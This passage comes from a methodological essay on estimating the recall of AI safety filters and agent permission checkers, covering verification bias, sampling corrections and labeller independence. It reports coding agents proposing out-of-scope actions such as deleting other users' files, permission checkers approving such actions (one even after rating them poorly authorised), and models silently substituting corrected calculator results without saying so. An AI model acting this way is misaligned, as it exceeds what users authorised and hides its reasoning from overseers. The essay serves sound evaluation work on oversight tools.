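| Harmless | 400 / 500 = 80% | 190 / 9,500 = 2.0% |
| Harmful | 440 / 600 = 73% | 150 / 9,400 = 1.6% |
| Neither (left out) | 400 / 500 = 80% | 150 / 9,400 = 1.6% |

Leaving out unresolved cases is common, and it gives the filter the better figure in both columns. Shang and colleagues, for instance, exclude outputs from their headline results when their panel of LLM judges reaches no majority. The effect depends on how many cases are excluded. Beno dropped only 1.5% of labels as unknown or out of bounds, which can't have changed the overall figures much.

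Sometimes the filter itself gives no usable answer. Medical tests do this too, and Pavlou and colleagues advise against dropping those patients from the analysis. They recommend a table with a third row for indeterminate results, and a conservative rule called "intention to diagnose", which counts an indeterminate result as a miss if the patient is ill and as a false alarm if the patient is healthy. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, 78 of the 285 heart vessels scanned could not be evaluated. Accuracy was 87% when these were excluded and 66% when they were included.

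The conservative rule may be too harsh on a test. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 heart-scan studies with a statistical model of the unreadable scans, and its estimates of sensitivity and specificity were close to those from excluding those scans. This is less reassuring for safety filters, because when an LLM refuses to judge a text, the reason is often the text's content, so the missing verdicts probably aren't a random sample.

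*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, also describes tabulating valid but inconclusive results separately from failed tests. For a safety filter, that means counting "unsure" verdicts separately from timeouts.

Beno's product asks the user for approval if the model fails to return a verdict, but Beno still counts the failure as a miss when the action was hazardous. This is a sensible way to measure the model, though it understates how well the product protects its user.

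### Permission checkers in three coding agents

Yang, Zhou and colleagues made several of these choices in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). They ran AmPermBench's 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. In each product, a permission checker, usually an LLM, approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions on the user's behalf. The researchers logged every action submitted to the checker and labelled it by rule, as authorised if every target it named was on the reference answer's permitted list and as out of scope otherwise. The checker's decisions didn't affect the labels, so the bias of discrepant resolution can't arise.

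Yang and colleagues later reran the checkers on the same actions, with the missing rules added to the users' requests. The last two columns show those results.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope approved, rules stated | Authorised blocked, rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% (two runs) | 3% |
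| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

The table is not a ranking of the three checkers, because each judged only the actions its own agent proposed, and the agents behaved differently. Codex's agent proposed 84 out-of-scope actions, while Claude Code's proposed 24. The products also send different kinds of action for checking. Of Claude Code's 128 tasks, 13 ended with an out-of-scope change, compared with 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. The 54% covers only actions submitted for checking, so it is comparable with the 70% that Ji and colleagues found for the classifier alone, not with their 81%. Even that comparison is inexact, because the models and the software version had changed in between.

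The 54% miss rate also varies between runs. Yang and colleagues had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 actions three times under the original requests, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. The miss rate ranged from 42% to 67% with no change in the actions or labels. At least 16 of the 24 actions count as misses if one approval is enough, but at most 10 do if the checker has to approve the action every time. An evaluator needs to decide in advance how many times to run the filter and how to combine the verdicts.

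A second result depends entirely on how one counts refusals. The researchers sent Claude Code's recorded requests to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and misses fell from 10 to 1 of the 24 out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's checker works in two stages. The first quickly approves whatever looks safe, and the second reasons about the rest. Opus 5.5 refused every one of the 197 requests that reached the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so all 23 blocks of out-of-scope actions were refusals.

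For the product, 1 miss in 24 is the right figure, because the other 23 actions would not have run. But it doesn't measure the model's judgement. The intention-to-diagnose rule would give 24 misses out of 24, and leaving out the refusals would leave one action, which the model missed. False blocks also rose from 23 to 134 on 224 authorised actions from a separate set of tests. Stronger models didn't reduce misses in the other two products either.

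### Whose failure the first figures measure

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any earlier command. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's and the checker approved it.

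Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted environment, owner and software component, and miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%. (The paper's abstract gives this range for the 132 actions, but the detailed results cover all 143.) So the original miss rates of 54%, 93% and 80% may not reflect failures of the checkers.

The checkers are arguably to blame. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation saying that the classifier blocks actions that "escalate beyond the task scope". Most people who ask for a clean-up don't mean their colleagues' files, and a checker can always block an action when in doubt. Some models also guessed better than others. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same actions under a common procedure, and the best setting blocked 71% of the out-of-scope actions but only 30% of the authorised ones. Its decisions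 must have reflected some useful information, though perhaps only that a command was unusually broad.

Some of the misses that remain once the rules are stated are clearly the checker's fault. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's checker rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway, nearly always commenting that the damage would be small or reversible. Other misses happen because the checker lacks information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, and neither Claude Code's checker nor Qwen Code's reads the earlier output that shows who owns the job. Under the common procedure with the rules stated, the miss rate on job cancellations was 60% without that output and 4% with it.

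One can also blame the user for leaving out the limits. The agents almost never proposed anything out of scope when requests named their target, but when requests gave only a range of tickets and dropped the word "my", Claude Code made out-of-scope proposals for 31% of them, Codex for 75% and Qwen Code for 31%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency in a larger benchmark of 2,208 prompts, where 56–68% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary. When Yang and colleagues reran all 384 tasks with the rules in the requests, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action.

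But people always leave things out, which is a large part of why guards exist. AmPermBench's requests also tell the agent to act without asking a follow-up question if the workspace contains enough information, which real users may not do.

Third, the benchmark may score checkers against a rule they were not shown. *SudoBench* (2026) isolates this problem with pairs of requests, one permitted and one forbidden, that look identical to the model unless it is told who has authorised what. Without that information, models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%. They handled 5.8% of pairs correctly and, in the remaining 4.6% or so, carried out only the forbidden request, so the correct answers were probably little more than chance.

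A checker that can't tell authorised actions from out-of-scope ones will block the same share of each, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate will add up to about 100%. In the November study, the two rates add up to 91% for Claude Code, 103% for Codex and 111% for Qwen Code. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two shares blocked in any of the three products.

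Ji and colleagues describe AmPermBench's reference answers as a mechanical application of each request's own limits. That description is fair for a request to cancel "my stale jobs", but it is hard to defend for the variant that mentions only "the stale jobs", because the permitted list still contains only one user's jobs.

The hidden-rule explanation fits the original figures best. They mostly measure how often a checker's assumptions about a vague request match the benchmark's. That matters to anyone who gives agents vague requests, but it is a poor test of whether a checker can enforce a limit. The 8–26% range is a better measure of that, but it is close to a best case because the added sentences state the rules that determined the labels.

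A benchmark that puts the rules into every request can also overlook a failure that is likely in ordinary use. When Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed an explicit statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts in *Overeager Coding Agents*, the share of Claude Code's runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They argue that an agent given the statement only has to match text rather than work out the limits for itself.

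Labellers can also have more information than the filter when it checks actions against a written policy. In Beno's study, the labellers worked from a detailed rulebook, while the models were at first given only one sentence per rule. Adding examples and counterexamples to clarify the rules' boundaries raised recall in all 23 models still available, by between 5.5 and 26.1 percentage points.

Beno also marks an item "unknown" if its label can't be decided from the filter's input, and leaves it out of the miss rate. In the November study, that rule would shrink the denominator from 143 out-of-scope actions to about 11, too few for a useful estimate. It would also leave out 132 actions that the user may well have regretted. It would be better to report two miss rates, one for actions that break a rule included in the checker's input and one for actions that break a rule missing from it, with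 every action assigned to its group before the checker runs.

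## Choosing which cases to check

After a developer decides what counts as a miss, reviewers have to look for misses. They can rarely read everything, so they tend to concentrate on the items the filter flagged and leave most unflagged items without a careful label, even though all the misses are among the unflagged items.

### Reading mostly flagged items

Suppose a filter screens 100,000 items and flags 1,000. Reviewers read all 1,000 and confirm that 600 are harmful. They also read a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged items and find 3 harmful ones. The filter flagged 600 of the 603 known harmful items, which looks like a recall of 99.5%.

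This is partial verification, and the 99.5% recall figure is wrong even though every label is right. The reviewers read every flagged item but only one in 99 of the unflagged ones, where they found 3 harmful items. If their sample is typical, the unflagged items contain about 3 × 99 = 297 harmful ones, so recall is 600 / 897, or 67%.

Pooling the two groups also inflates the false-alarm rate, which makes the filter look worse than it is. The filter flagged 400 of the 1,397 harmless items that the reviewers read, or 29%. After scaling up, the rate is 400 out of about 99,100, or 0.4%.

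Some evaluations check no negatives. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation* examines the studies behind a procedure that police officers use to judge whether someone is on drugs. In two of the three, the researchers ran toxicology tests only on people who had failed the officers' assessment. Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, calls this extreme verification bias. No formula can correct for it, because any number of misses would fit the data. A developer in this position can still compare two filters on the same traffic by checking everything either one flags. If one catches 600 harmful items and the other 500, the first has 1.2 times the recall of the second, however many harmful items both missed.

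### The Begg and Greenes correction

The standard correction for partial verification dates from 1983 and carries the names of the statisticians Begg and Greenes. It starts from Bayes' rule. Recall is the probability that the filter flags an item, given that the item is harmful, and it equals

P(harmful | flagged) × P(flagged) / [P(harmful | flagged) × P(flagged) + P(harmful | unflagged) × P(unflagged)].

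The developer knows the shares of flagged and unflagged items exactly, because the filter ran on everything. Only the two harm rates need estimating, and the checked items supply them. Let *n*₁ be the number of flagged items, *v*₁ the number of those that reviewers checked, and *h*₁ the number they found harmful, with *n*₀, *v*₀ and *h*₀ for the unflagged items. Then

recall = *n*₁(*h*₁ / *v*₁) / [*n*₁(*h*₁ / *v*₁) + *n*₀(*h*₀ / *v*₀)].

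Inverse-probability weighting leads to the same formula. Each checked item represents itself and any similar unchecked items, so its weight is 1 divided by its probability of selection. In the example, each flagged item has a weight of 1 and each unflagged item a weight of 99. The weights of the harmful items add up to 600 for flagged items and 297 for unflagged items. Weighting is the more flexible of the two methods because each item can have its own probability of selection.

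*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through a hypothetical cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5. Among biopsied patients, sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%. Correcting for the patients who weren't biopsied raises the 50 cancers to 67 (50 × 100 / 75) and the 5 to 50 (5 × 400 / 40). Sensitivity then falls to 57%, and specificity rises from 58% to 91%.

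Statisticians have since added other methods, including multiple imputation, which fills in the missing labels several times using the other recorded data. In simulations by Arifin and Yusof (2025, *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*), two new resampling methods gave results comparable to those of the Begg and Greenes method, weighting and imputation. A developer therefore has little to gain from searching for a better formula. How the items were selected for checking matters more, and so does the number of misses among the checked items.

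### How much a handful of misses can tell

The 67% estimate is based on only 3 harmful items in 1,000. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 0.06% to 0.87%, or about 61 to 865 misses among the 99,000 unflagged items. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 41% to 91%.

Even a random sample of 1,000 unflagged items with no misses would have been compatible with a recall of about 67%, because a sample of that size has about a 5% chance of containing no misses when there are 297 among the unflagged items. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for this case, for algorithms that search electronic health records (EHRs). It allows 2.5% in each tail instead of 5% in one, which reduces the lower limit on recall here to about 62%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012)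 warns that in document search, too, a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant and give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

Cronin and Vickers show how far the corrected figure moves when one patient's result changes. The filter example behaves in almost the same way:

| Misses found in the sample | Corrected sensitivity, cancer scan (40 of 400 negatives checked) | Corrected recall, safety filter (1,000 of 99,000 unflagged items checked) |
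|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 55% |
| 4 | 63% | 60% |
| 3 | 69% | 67% |
| 2 | 77% | 75% |
| 1 | 87% | 86% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The filter's reviewers read 25 times as many negatives as the doctors biopsied, but their estimate is just as uncertain. It would become more precise if they found more misses. Reading 10,000 unflagged items and finding 30 harmful ones would give the same estimate of 67%, but with an interval of roughly 59% to 75%.

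Published medical results have rested on samples this small. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a self-administered test for the virus that causes cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 women had the reference examination. The test's corrected sensitivity was 100%, because none of the examined women with a negative test was ill. If one had been, it would have fallen to 70%. By contrast, a heart study with 32 false negatives reported a corrected sensitivity of 65%, which would change only to 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40.

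Confidence intervals help, but the usual ways of computing them can fail when there are few misses. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the checked items. If those items include no misses, no resample will either, and the interval will show perfect recall with no uncertainty. In simulations of 5,000 people, of whom doctors checked 10%, Cronin and Vickers found that 95% bootstrap intervals for accuracy across all thresholds contained the true value only 77% of the time. They estimated that such a study is about as precise as a fully checked one with 100 patients.

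Their simulated doctors mostly checked people with high test scores, as real doctors do. They suggest planning ahead and checking a random sample of negatives large enough to contain a reasonable number of misses. In medicine, this is expensive and sometimes unethical because it means performing biopsies on people who seem healthy. A safety filter's developer faces only the expense and any limits on reading users' data.

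### When users and incidents choose the cases

The correction and the weighting both assume that, among items with the same recorded features, reviewers are no more likely to check a harmful item than a harmless one. Statisticians call such data "missing at random". A random sample meets this condition by design. With any other selection, the developer has to argue that the condition holds. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that the data cannot test it, because nobody recorded the information that would expose a problem.

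User reports badly violate the assumption. Suppose that nobody samples the 99,000 unflagged items, but users report 500 of them and reviewers find 100 of those harmful. Applying the correction means assuming that 20% of all unflagged items are harmful, which gives 19,800 misses and a recall of 3%. Adding only the 100 known misses to the 600 catches gives a recall of 86%. If there are really about 300 misses, the true recall is about 67%, so the first figure is far too low and the second much too high. Reviewers can't tell from the reports where between the two figures the true recall lies.

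Incident logs are worse, because they contain almost nothing but harm that somebody noticed. A dangerous command that happened to do no damage may not appear in the log. The number of logged misses can rise because people started looking harder, even if the filter didn't get worse.

In a close parallel from sport, the US National Basketball Association (NBA) publishes reviews of its referees' decisions in the last two minutes of games. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (2026) notes that missed fouls become known only if the league's own review finds them and the league judges them material. Since the rule for selecting them is unknown, the paper uses an estimator that doesn't require knowing it.

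A developer can still use user reports without bias by treating the reported items as a separate group. In the example, reviewers read all 500 reported items and find 100 harmful, each with a weight of 1. They then read a random 1,000 of the other 98,500 and find, say, 2 harmful, each with a weight of 98.5. The estimated total is 100 + 197 = 297 misses, which again gives an estimated recall of 67%. This works because, before anyone draws the sample, the system has already recorded which items users reported.

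A random sample can also become biased if some of the selected cases are never checked. De Groot and colleagues cite a prostate cancer study in which 145 of 1,000 men qualified for the reference test but 54 of them never had it, for unknown reasons. Reviewers of agent sessions might similarly skip the longest transcripts, where a harmful step is easiest to hide. The developer should count the skipped items and show how much recall would change if they were all misses.

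### A careful review for some and a cheap one for the rest

Developers can label unflagged items too, but with a quicker review. Experts might read what the filter flagged, while an LLM judge or a hurried annotator labels the rest. Under this approach, called differential verification, every item has a label, but the filter's decision determines which of two reference standards the label comes from.

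De Groot and colleagues give the example of a test used to rule out a broken elbow, in which the patient tries to straighten the arm. Patients who failed had an X-ray. Those who passed got a telephone call 7 to 10 days later, and came back for an X-ray only if their answers raised concern. But 181 patients who passed had an X-ray against the study's protocol. De Groot and colleagues assumed that these patients were typical of everyone who passed, and used their results to estimate the share of passing patients who had no fracture. This estimate was lower than the share the study had reported, and below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture safely.

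A quick review can bias the recall estimate in either direction. In the random sample of 1,000 unflagged items, 3 are harmful, and each wrong label changes the estimated number of misses by 99. If the reader recognises only one of the three, the estimate is 99 misses and a recall of 86%. If the reader recognises all three but also wrongly labels 5 of the 997 harmless items as harmful, the estimate is 792 misses and a recall of 43%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* likewise finds that the direction of the bias depends on factors including how accurate the second test is and how many patients receive it.

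Medical researchers have tried to measure how much such flaws matter. Pavlou and colleagues discuss two large comparisons, published in 1999 and 2006, of studies with and without particular flaws. Both used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is true positives times true negatives, divided by false positives times false negatives. Studies with differential verification had odds ratios 2.2 times as high as studies without it in the earlier comparison and 1.6 times as high in the later one. Chance could account for the difference in the later comparison. Neither comparison found a consistent effect of partial verification.

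That second result is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Pavlou and colleagues explain, a flaw that pushes sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions may leave the odds ratio almost unchanged. In the filter example, the odds ratio doesn't change at all. Among the checked items, it is (600 × 997) / (400 × 3), or about 499. Scaling up multiplies both 997 and 3 by 99, and the two factors cancel. The odds ratio is therefore the same whether recall is 99.5% or 67%.

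### Sampling the unflagged items

A simple random sample of unflagged items is unbiased but inefficient, because nearly everything in it is harmless. The developer can make the sample more efficient by dividing the items into strata and sampling the more suspicious strata more heavily.

1. Fix the period, the version of the filter and its threshold, and count the flagged and unflagged items.
2. Divide the unflagged items into strata by the filter's own score and by the verdict of a second detector, preferably one that works differently. A cheap first review can serve as the second detector.
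3. Give every stratum a selection probability above zero, draw the items at random, and store each item's probability with it.
4. Have reviewers label all the selected items, from every stratum, to the same standard.
5. Weight each harmful item by 1 divided by its probability, add up the weights, and compute an interval that allows for strata where reviewers found nothing.

Tang and colleagues add that the developer has to fix the strata before anyone sees a label. The developer should use the filter's scores only to decide how many items to draw from each stratum, and never as labels for items that nobody read.

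Here is how it might look with the same 99,000 unflagged items and the same budget of 1,000 readings:

| Filter score | Second detector | Items | Read | Chance of selection | Harmful found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below threshold | Flags | 400 | 200 | 1 in 2 | 50 | 100 |
| Just below threshold | Passes | 2,600 | 130 | 1 in 20 | 3 | 60 |
| Low | Flags | 2,000 | 200 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 100 |
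| Low | Passes | 94,000 | 470 | 1 in 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 99,000 | 1,000 | | 63 | 260 |

The reviewers find 63 misses instead of 3, and estimated recall is 600 / 860, or 70%. But most of the uncertainty comes from the last row, which adds no misses to the estimate. The reviewers find no harmful items among the 470 they check there, but the stratum could still contain about 595 misses, and recall could then be as low as 41% even if the other three rows were exactly right. Neither piece of software flags the items in this row, so any harmful items that both miss would be here. Skipping the row would mean assuming that it contains no misses.

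The stratum where harm is rarest therefore determines how large the whole sample must be. As a rough rule, if reviewers find no misses in *m* random items from a stratum of *N*, they can say with 95% confidence that it contains at most about 3*N* / *m* misses. To lower that limit to 60 for the last row, they would have to read about 4,700 of its items and find no misses. Recall would then be at least 65%, again taking the other rows as exact.

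Tang and colleagues suggest using a random pilot sample to decide how to divide the remaining readings among the strata. Their rule, known as Neyman allocation, gives each stratum a share proportional to its size times √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of harmful items in it. A stratum with no misses in the pilot would get no further readings, so they add half a miss to each stratum's count of misses and one to its count of items read. The adjusted rule assigns about three-quarters of any further readings to the last row of the table.

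They switch to this allocation only if they expect a worthwhile gain over simple random sampling. In their simulations, it made the estimates more precise when misses clustered in certain strata but helped little when the risk score predicted misses poorly. Simple random sampling is a reasonable default for a developer without a good second detector.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to find cases of harm to pregnant women in police reports of car crashes, is a good example of how to document such a sample. It drew extra reports from the range of scores where the model was least certain, and random ones from both ends of the scale. It publishes the size of each stratum, the number of reports drawn and the resulting selection probabilities, and gives both the weighted and unweighted results. The sample covers only reports that had passed a first stage of screening,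 so the measured sensitivity applies only within that group.

Even a stratified sample can leave wide intervals around recall estimates. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested LLM scanners that read transcripts of AI agents attempting a benchmark and look for faults in the benchmark itself, such as broken tools or leaked answers. They calculated that a usable estimate of recall needs about 100 confirmed faults, which means reading around 1,000 transcripts if 10% have faults. To save work, they aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark and weighted the results, but they still confirmed fewer than 100 faults. For broken tools, the better of the two scanners had an estimated recall of 74%, with an interval from 42% to 100%.

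### An audit of agent traces

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, October 2026) is an audit that applied this kind of sampling to detectors of agent behaviour. The researchers gave language models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Models often used the correct number without rerunning the calculation or mentioning the error. The researchers call this a quiet replacement, and wrote a rule-based detector to flag it in the trace, the step-by-step record of what the model did.

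Two annotators then judged 60 of these calculator faults without seeing the detector's verdicts. Half came at random from the 1,020 events that the detector had flagged, and half from 2,148 that it had not. The first annotator could decide 47 cases, confirming 20 of 23 flagged events and finding 10 quiet replacements among 24 unflagged ones. Unweighted recall is therefore 20 / 30, or 67%. Weighting each group by its size gives about 887 catches and 895 misses, which lowers recall to 50%. The second annotator's judgments gave a weighted recall of 71%.

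With so few events, sampling error alone is large. Even if the estimated number of catches were exact, the sample of unflagged events would be consistent with a recall of roughly 39% to 65% by the first annotator's labels and 51% to 89% by the second's.

The definition of a quiet replacement matters as much. In 8 of the 10 misses the first annotator counted, the model had run the same calculation again, which the definition excludes. Leaving those out raises recall from 50% to 83%. The annotators agreed on whether an event was a quiet replacement in only 24 of 42 cases (kappa 0.17). Reading ten times as many events would narrow the intervals but wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

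The pooled figure also depends heavily on one model, nemotron-3-ultra, which tended to get stuck calling the calculator over and over. It produced 1,006 of the 3,168 events, including 905 of the 2,148 unflagged ones. Sampling each model separately would have shown whether the detector's recall differs between models.

The blind random sample produced lower agreement with one detector than an earlier review in the same project. In that review, one author checked 90 traces with the automatic labels in view, having chosen them partly by what the detectors flagged. The reviewer accepted all the labels in a single step for 67 of the 90, and agreed with the detector in all 19 cases on whether a model had recovered from a fault. The blind annotators, working from randomly drawn traces, agreed with the same detector in 17 of 20 and 17 of 18 cases. The gap is small, and some of it may be chance, but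 the perfect score was partly to be expected because Adeniji and colleagues had used the first review to improve that detector.

### Planting cases whose answer is known

Evaluators can also create rare events instead of searching for them, as in the calculator experiment. The researchers introduced the errors themselves, so they knew where each one was and what the correct result would have been. A filter's developer can similarly add 200 harmful requests to the traffic and count how many the filter flags. The developer then knows the denominator for recall, nobody has to read thousands of harmless items, and the test can be repeated whenever the filter changes.

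The resulting recall applies to harmful items like the planted ones, and real ones may differ. Test writers tend to write recognisable cases, while real users may make a request indirectly or spread it over many messages. Medical studies that compare clearly ill patients with healthy volunteers have a similar problem. In the 1999 comparison that Pavlou and colleagues discuss, studies with a separate control group had odds ratios three times as high as those from studies of an ordinary clinical population. In the 2006 comparison, the factor was almost five for studies of severe cases and healthy controls, though the confidence interval was very wide.

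Adeniji and colleagues show that the setting can matter a lot even when the planted fault comes from the same tool. On arithmetic, three of the models re-ran a faulty calculation in 41–70% of cases. On chemistry problems with the same calculator, no model ever did, and the share of decidable cases in which a model used the wrong result rose from 11% to 63%. The chemistry numbers were harder to check mentally, and the planted errors were somewhat different, so the size of the change is uncertain. But someone who measured checking only on arithmetic would have badly misjudged what happened in chemistry.

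Planting a fault also doesn't determine every label. The researchers knew which calculator results were wrong, yet the two blind annotators often disagreed about whether a model had verified a result (kappa of 0.29). Similarly, a developer testing a safety filter knows that a planted request is harmful, but someone still has to judge whether the response is harmful.

Mohl and colleagues planted some faults while writing the scanners' instructions, because clear faults were scarce in their development data. They based the published scores only on faults that arose naturally.

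## Keeping the labels independent of the filter

Even a well-drawn sample gives the wrong recall if the filter has influenced its labels. Labellers' oversights matter less when they are unrelated to the filter. In the running example, the filter flags 400 of 500 harmful items. If the labellers' only mistake is to overlook a random fifth of those 500, measured recall stays at 80%. Measured recall is inflated when labellers are more likely to recognise the harmful items that the filter flagged than the ones it missed.

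A filter can cause this in four ways. In each row below, true recall is 80% and nobody labels a harmless item as harmful.

| The filter's influence | Invented example | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers see its verdict | They recognise 90% of the harmful items it flagged and 50% of those it missed | 360 / 410 = 88% |
| Its verdict is part of the label | It replaces one of three labellers in a majority vote | 384 / 448 = 86% |
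| The labeller is a related model | The labeller overlooks 40 of the 400 catches and 60 of the 100 misses | 360 / 400 = 90% |
| Labellers and filter share a policy | The policy leaves out 50 of the harmful items, of which the filter flags 10 | 390 / 450 = 87% |

### Visible verdicts and borrowed votes

Doctors who know that a test was positive may search harder for signs of disease. Pavlou and colleagues call this diagnostic review bias. A safety reviewer may likewise study a flagged item closely and skim an unflagged one. This usually raises measured recall, although a reviewer who distrusts the filter might look harder for its misses, which would lower measured recall.

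*Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), a study of why AI agents refuse tasks, used an LLM judge to sort the agents' behaviour into three classes and a human annotator to check a sample. The annotator agreed with the judge on all 30 records in a first round, where the judge's labels were visible, and on 29 of 32 in a second, where they were hidden until the annotator had answered. Agreement was lower in the blind round, as expected, but even if hiding the labels had no effect, all three disagreements would fall in that round about 13% of the time. The paper treats the first round only as evidence that the three classes are easy to tell apart.

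A filter has even more influence when its verdict is part of the label, a problem doctors call incorporation bias. Pavlou and colleagues cite a study of how well X-rays and CT scans detect faulty brain shunts. Its reference standard was the surgeons' decision to operate, and the surgeons had looked at those same X-rays and scans. Such overlap raises measured sensitivity and specificity.

Measured recall can be inflated when a safety filter votes on the labels used to test it. Suppose a filter catches 400 of 500 harmful items, and three labellers each recognise 80% of harmful items, independently of one another and of the filter. Their majority recognises about 90% of both the filter's catches and its misses, so measured recall is correct. If the filter replaces one labeller, a harmful item it flagged needs only one of the two remaining votes, while one it missed needs both. The majority then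 recognises 384 of the 400 catches but only 64 of the 100 misses, which raises measured recall from 80% to about 86%. A developer could cause this accidentally by putting an LLM on the labelling panel and later testing the same LLM as a filter.

### Labels from a related model

Researchers often suspect LLM judges of favouring models from the same company. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (December 2025), Said and Sani gave three chatbots 480 harmful prompts, half of them in the West African language Hausa. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all 1,440 responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged a random 150 again. The Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated 18% safe. Both judges rated 40% of Claude 4.5 Opus's responses safe. Said and Sani conclude that the Gemini judge has a "kinship bias".

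So few responses are weak evidence for that conclusion. The percentages fit 50 responses per model, which would mean one judge counted 13 as safe and the other counted 9. Even if the judges disagreed on only those four, with GPT-4o stricter each time, all four disagreements would go the same way by chance one time in eight. GPT-4o may also have been the judge in error. The three chatbots also include GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model, and the paper doesn't compare the two judges on its responses.

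Human labels could have helped settle the question. Two experts labelled 270 responses, but Said and Sani report the results only for the three chatbots together. The Gemini judge passed 26 responses that the experts considered unsafe. Said and Sani report this as a false negative rate of 9.6%, which they calculate by dividing by all 270 responses. The judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses.

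Shang and colleagues detected no favouritism in their tests of AI agents. For each of four models that shared a vendor with one of their three judges, they replaced that judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and judged the model's outputs again. The share rated safe moved by at most 2.0 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. But replacing one of three judges can change a safe-or-unsafe verdict only when the other two disagree, so a bias that has little effect on a panel's verdicts could still matter when a single judge decides.

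Both studies concern judges related to the model that wrote the responses. A labeller related to the filter is a more direct danger when measuring the filter's recall, because two models with similar training may miss the same harmful responses even if the labeller isn't biased towards the filter. Leniency towards a chatbot's responses inflates measured recall only if the judge passes a larger share of the harmful responses the filter missed than of those it caught. This is probably the case, because a lenient judge is most likely to pass borderline responses, which filters also tend to miss.

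### When sharing a policy is legitimate

The filter and the labellers may also agree because they follow the same written rules, which is usually what the developer wants. If a company bans personalised medical advice, its labellers should apply that ban, and a filter that takes the policy as input should benefit from it. The resulting recall fairly measures how well the filter enforces the policy.

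When the filter and the labellers share a policy, measured recall overstates how well the filter catches harm in general, because both will miss any harm the policy omits and flag anything harmless it bans. Sharing a policy is therefore legitimate when people apply it by reading the items themselves and the developer names the policy beside the result. It is much less fair in a comparison with filters built for other rules, and it is not legitimate if the developer revises the policy to fit what the filter already catches.

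*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, February 2026) is a good test case. CourtGuard is a filter in which one LLM argues that a chatbot's response is harmful, another defends the response, and a third scores the debate. All three receive passages from OpenAI's usage policies and from the safety standard of MLCommons, an industry consortium.

CourtGuard had a recall of 0.957 on a set of 850 responses, mostly to attempts to trick chatbots into giving harmful help. This was the highest recall of all the filters tested on that set. Three people labelled each response under the MLCommons policy, and the majority label was "harmful" for 345 responses. CourtGuard flagged 330 of those, as well as 55 of the 505 harmless responses, a false-alarm rate of 11%.

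Suleymanov and colleagues discuss the shared policy only for a competing filter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy as input. They say its strong result is expected because its prompt follows the MLCommons taxonomy that the annotators used. The same explanation applies to CourtGuard, which retrieves its passages partly from a five-page condensed version of the MLCommons standard.

The shared text probably isn't the main reason for CourtGuard's recall of 0.957, though. A version with only the MLCommons policy had a recall of 0.893. Adding OpenAI's policy, which the annotators did not use, raised it to 0.957 and barely changed the false-alarm rate. WildGuard, an open filter that receives neither policy, had a recall of 0.942, with a higher false-alarm rate (15%). So 0.957 is a reasonable estimate of recall under the MLCommons policy on these attacks if the annotators worked without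 seeing CourtGuard's verdicts, which the paper doesn't specify.

### The labels that CourtGuard disputed

Suleymanov and colleagues also used CourtGuard to audit existing labels, where its influence is much harder to defend. They ran it on 1,785 items from eight benchmarks, and three people reviewed cases where it disagreed with the benchmark's label. A label changed only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning. The procedure combines discrepant resolution with reviewers who know the filter's verdict and have read its arguments. FAR.AI's reviewers, by contrast, relabelled their disputed items blind.

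Requiring unanimity protects the original labels against careless changes. But every change had to go CourtGuard's way, so the audit could only improve its score. The published counts show the effect:

| Filter | Recall before | Recall after | Correct verdicts before | Correct verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
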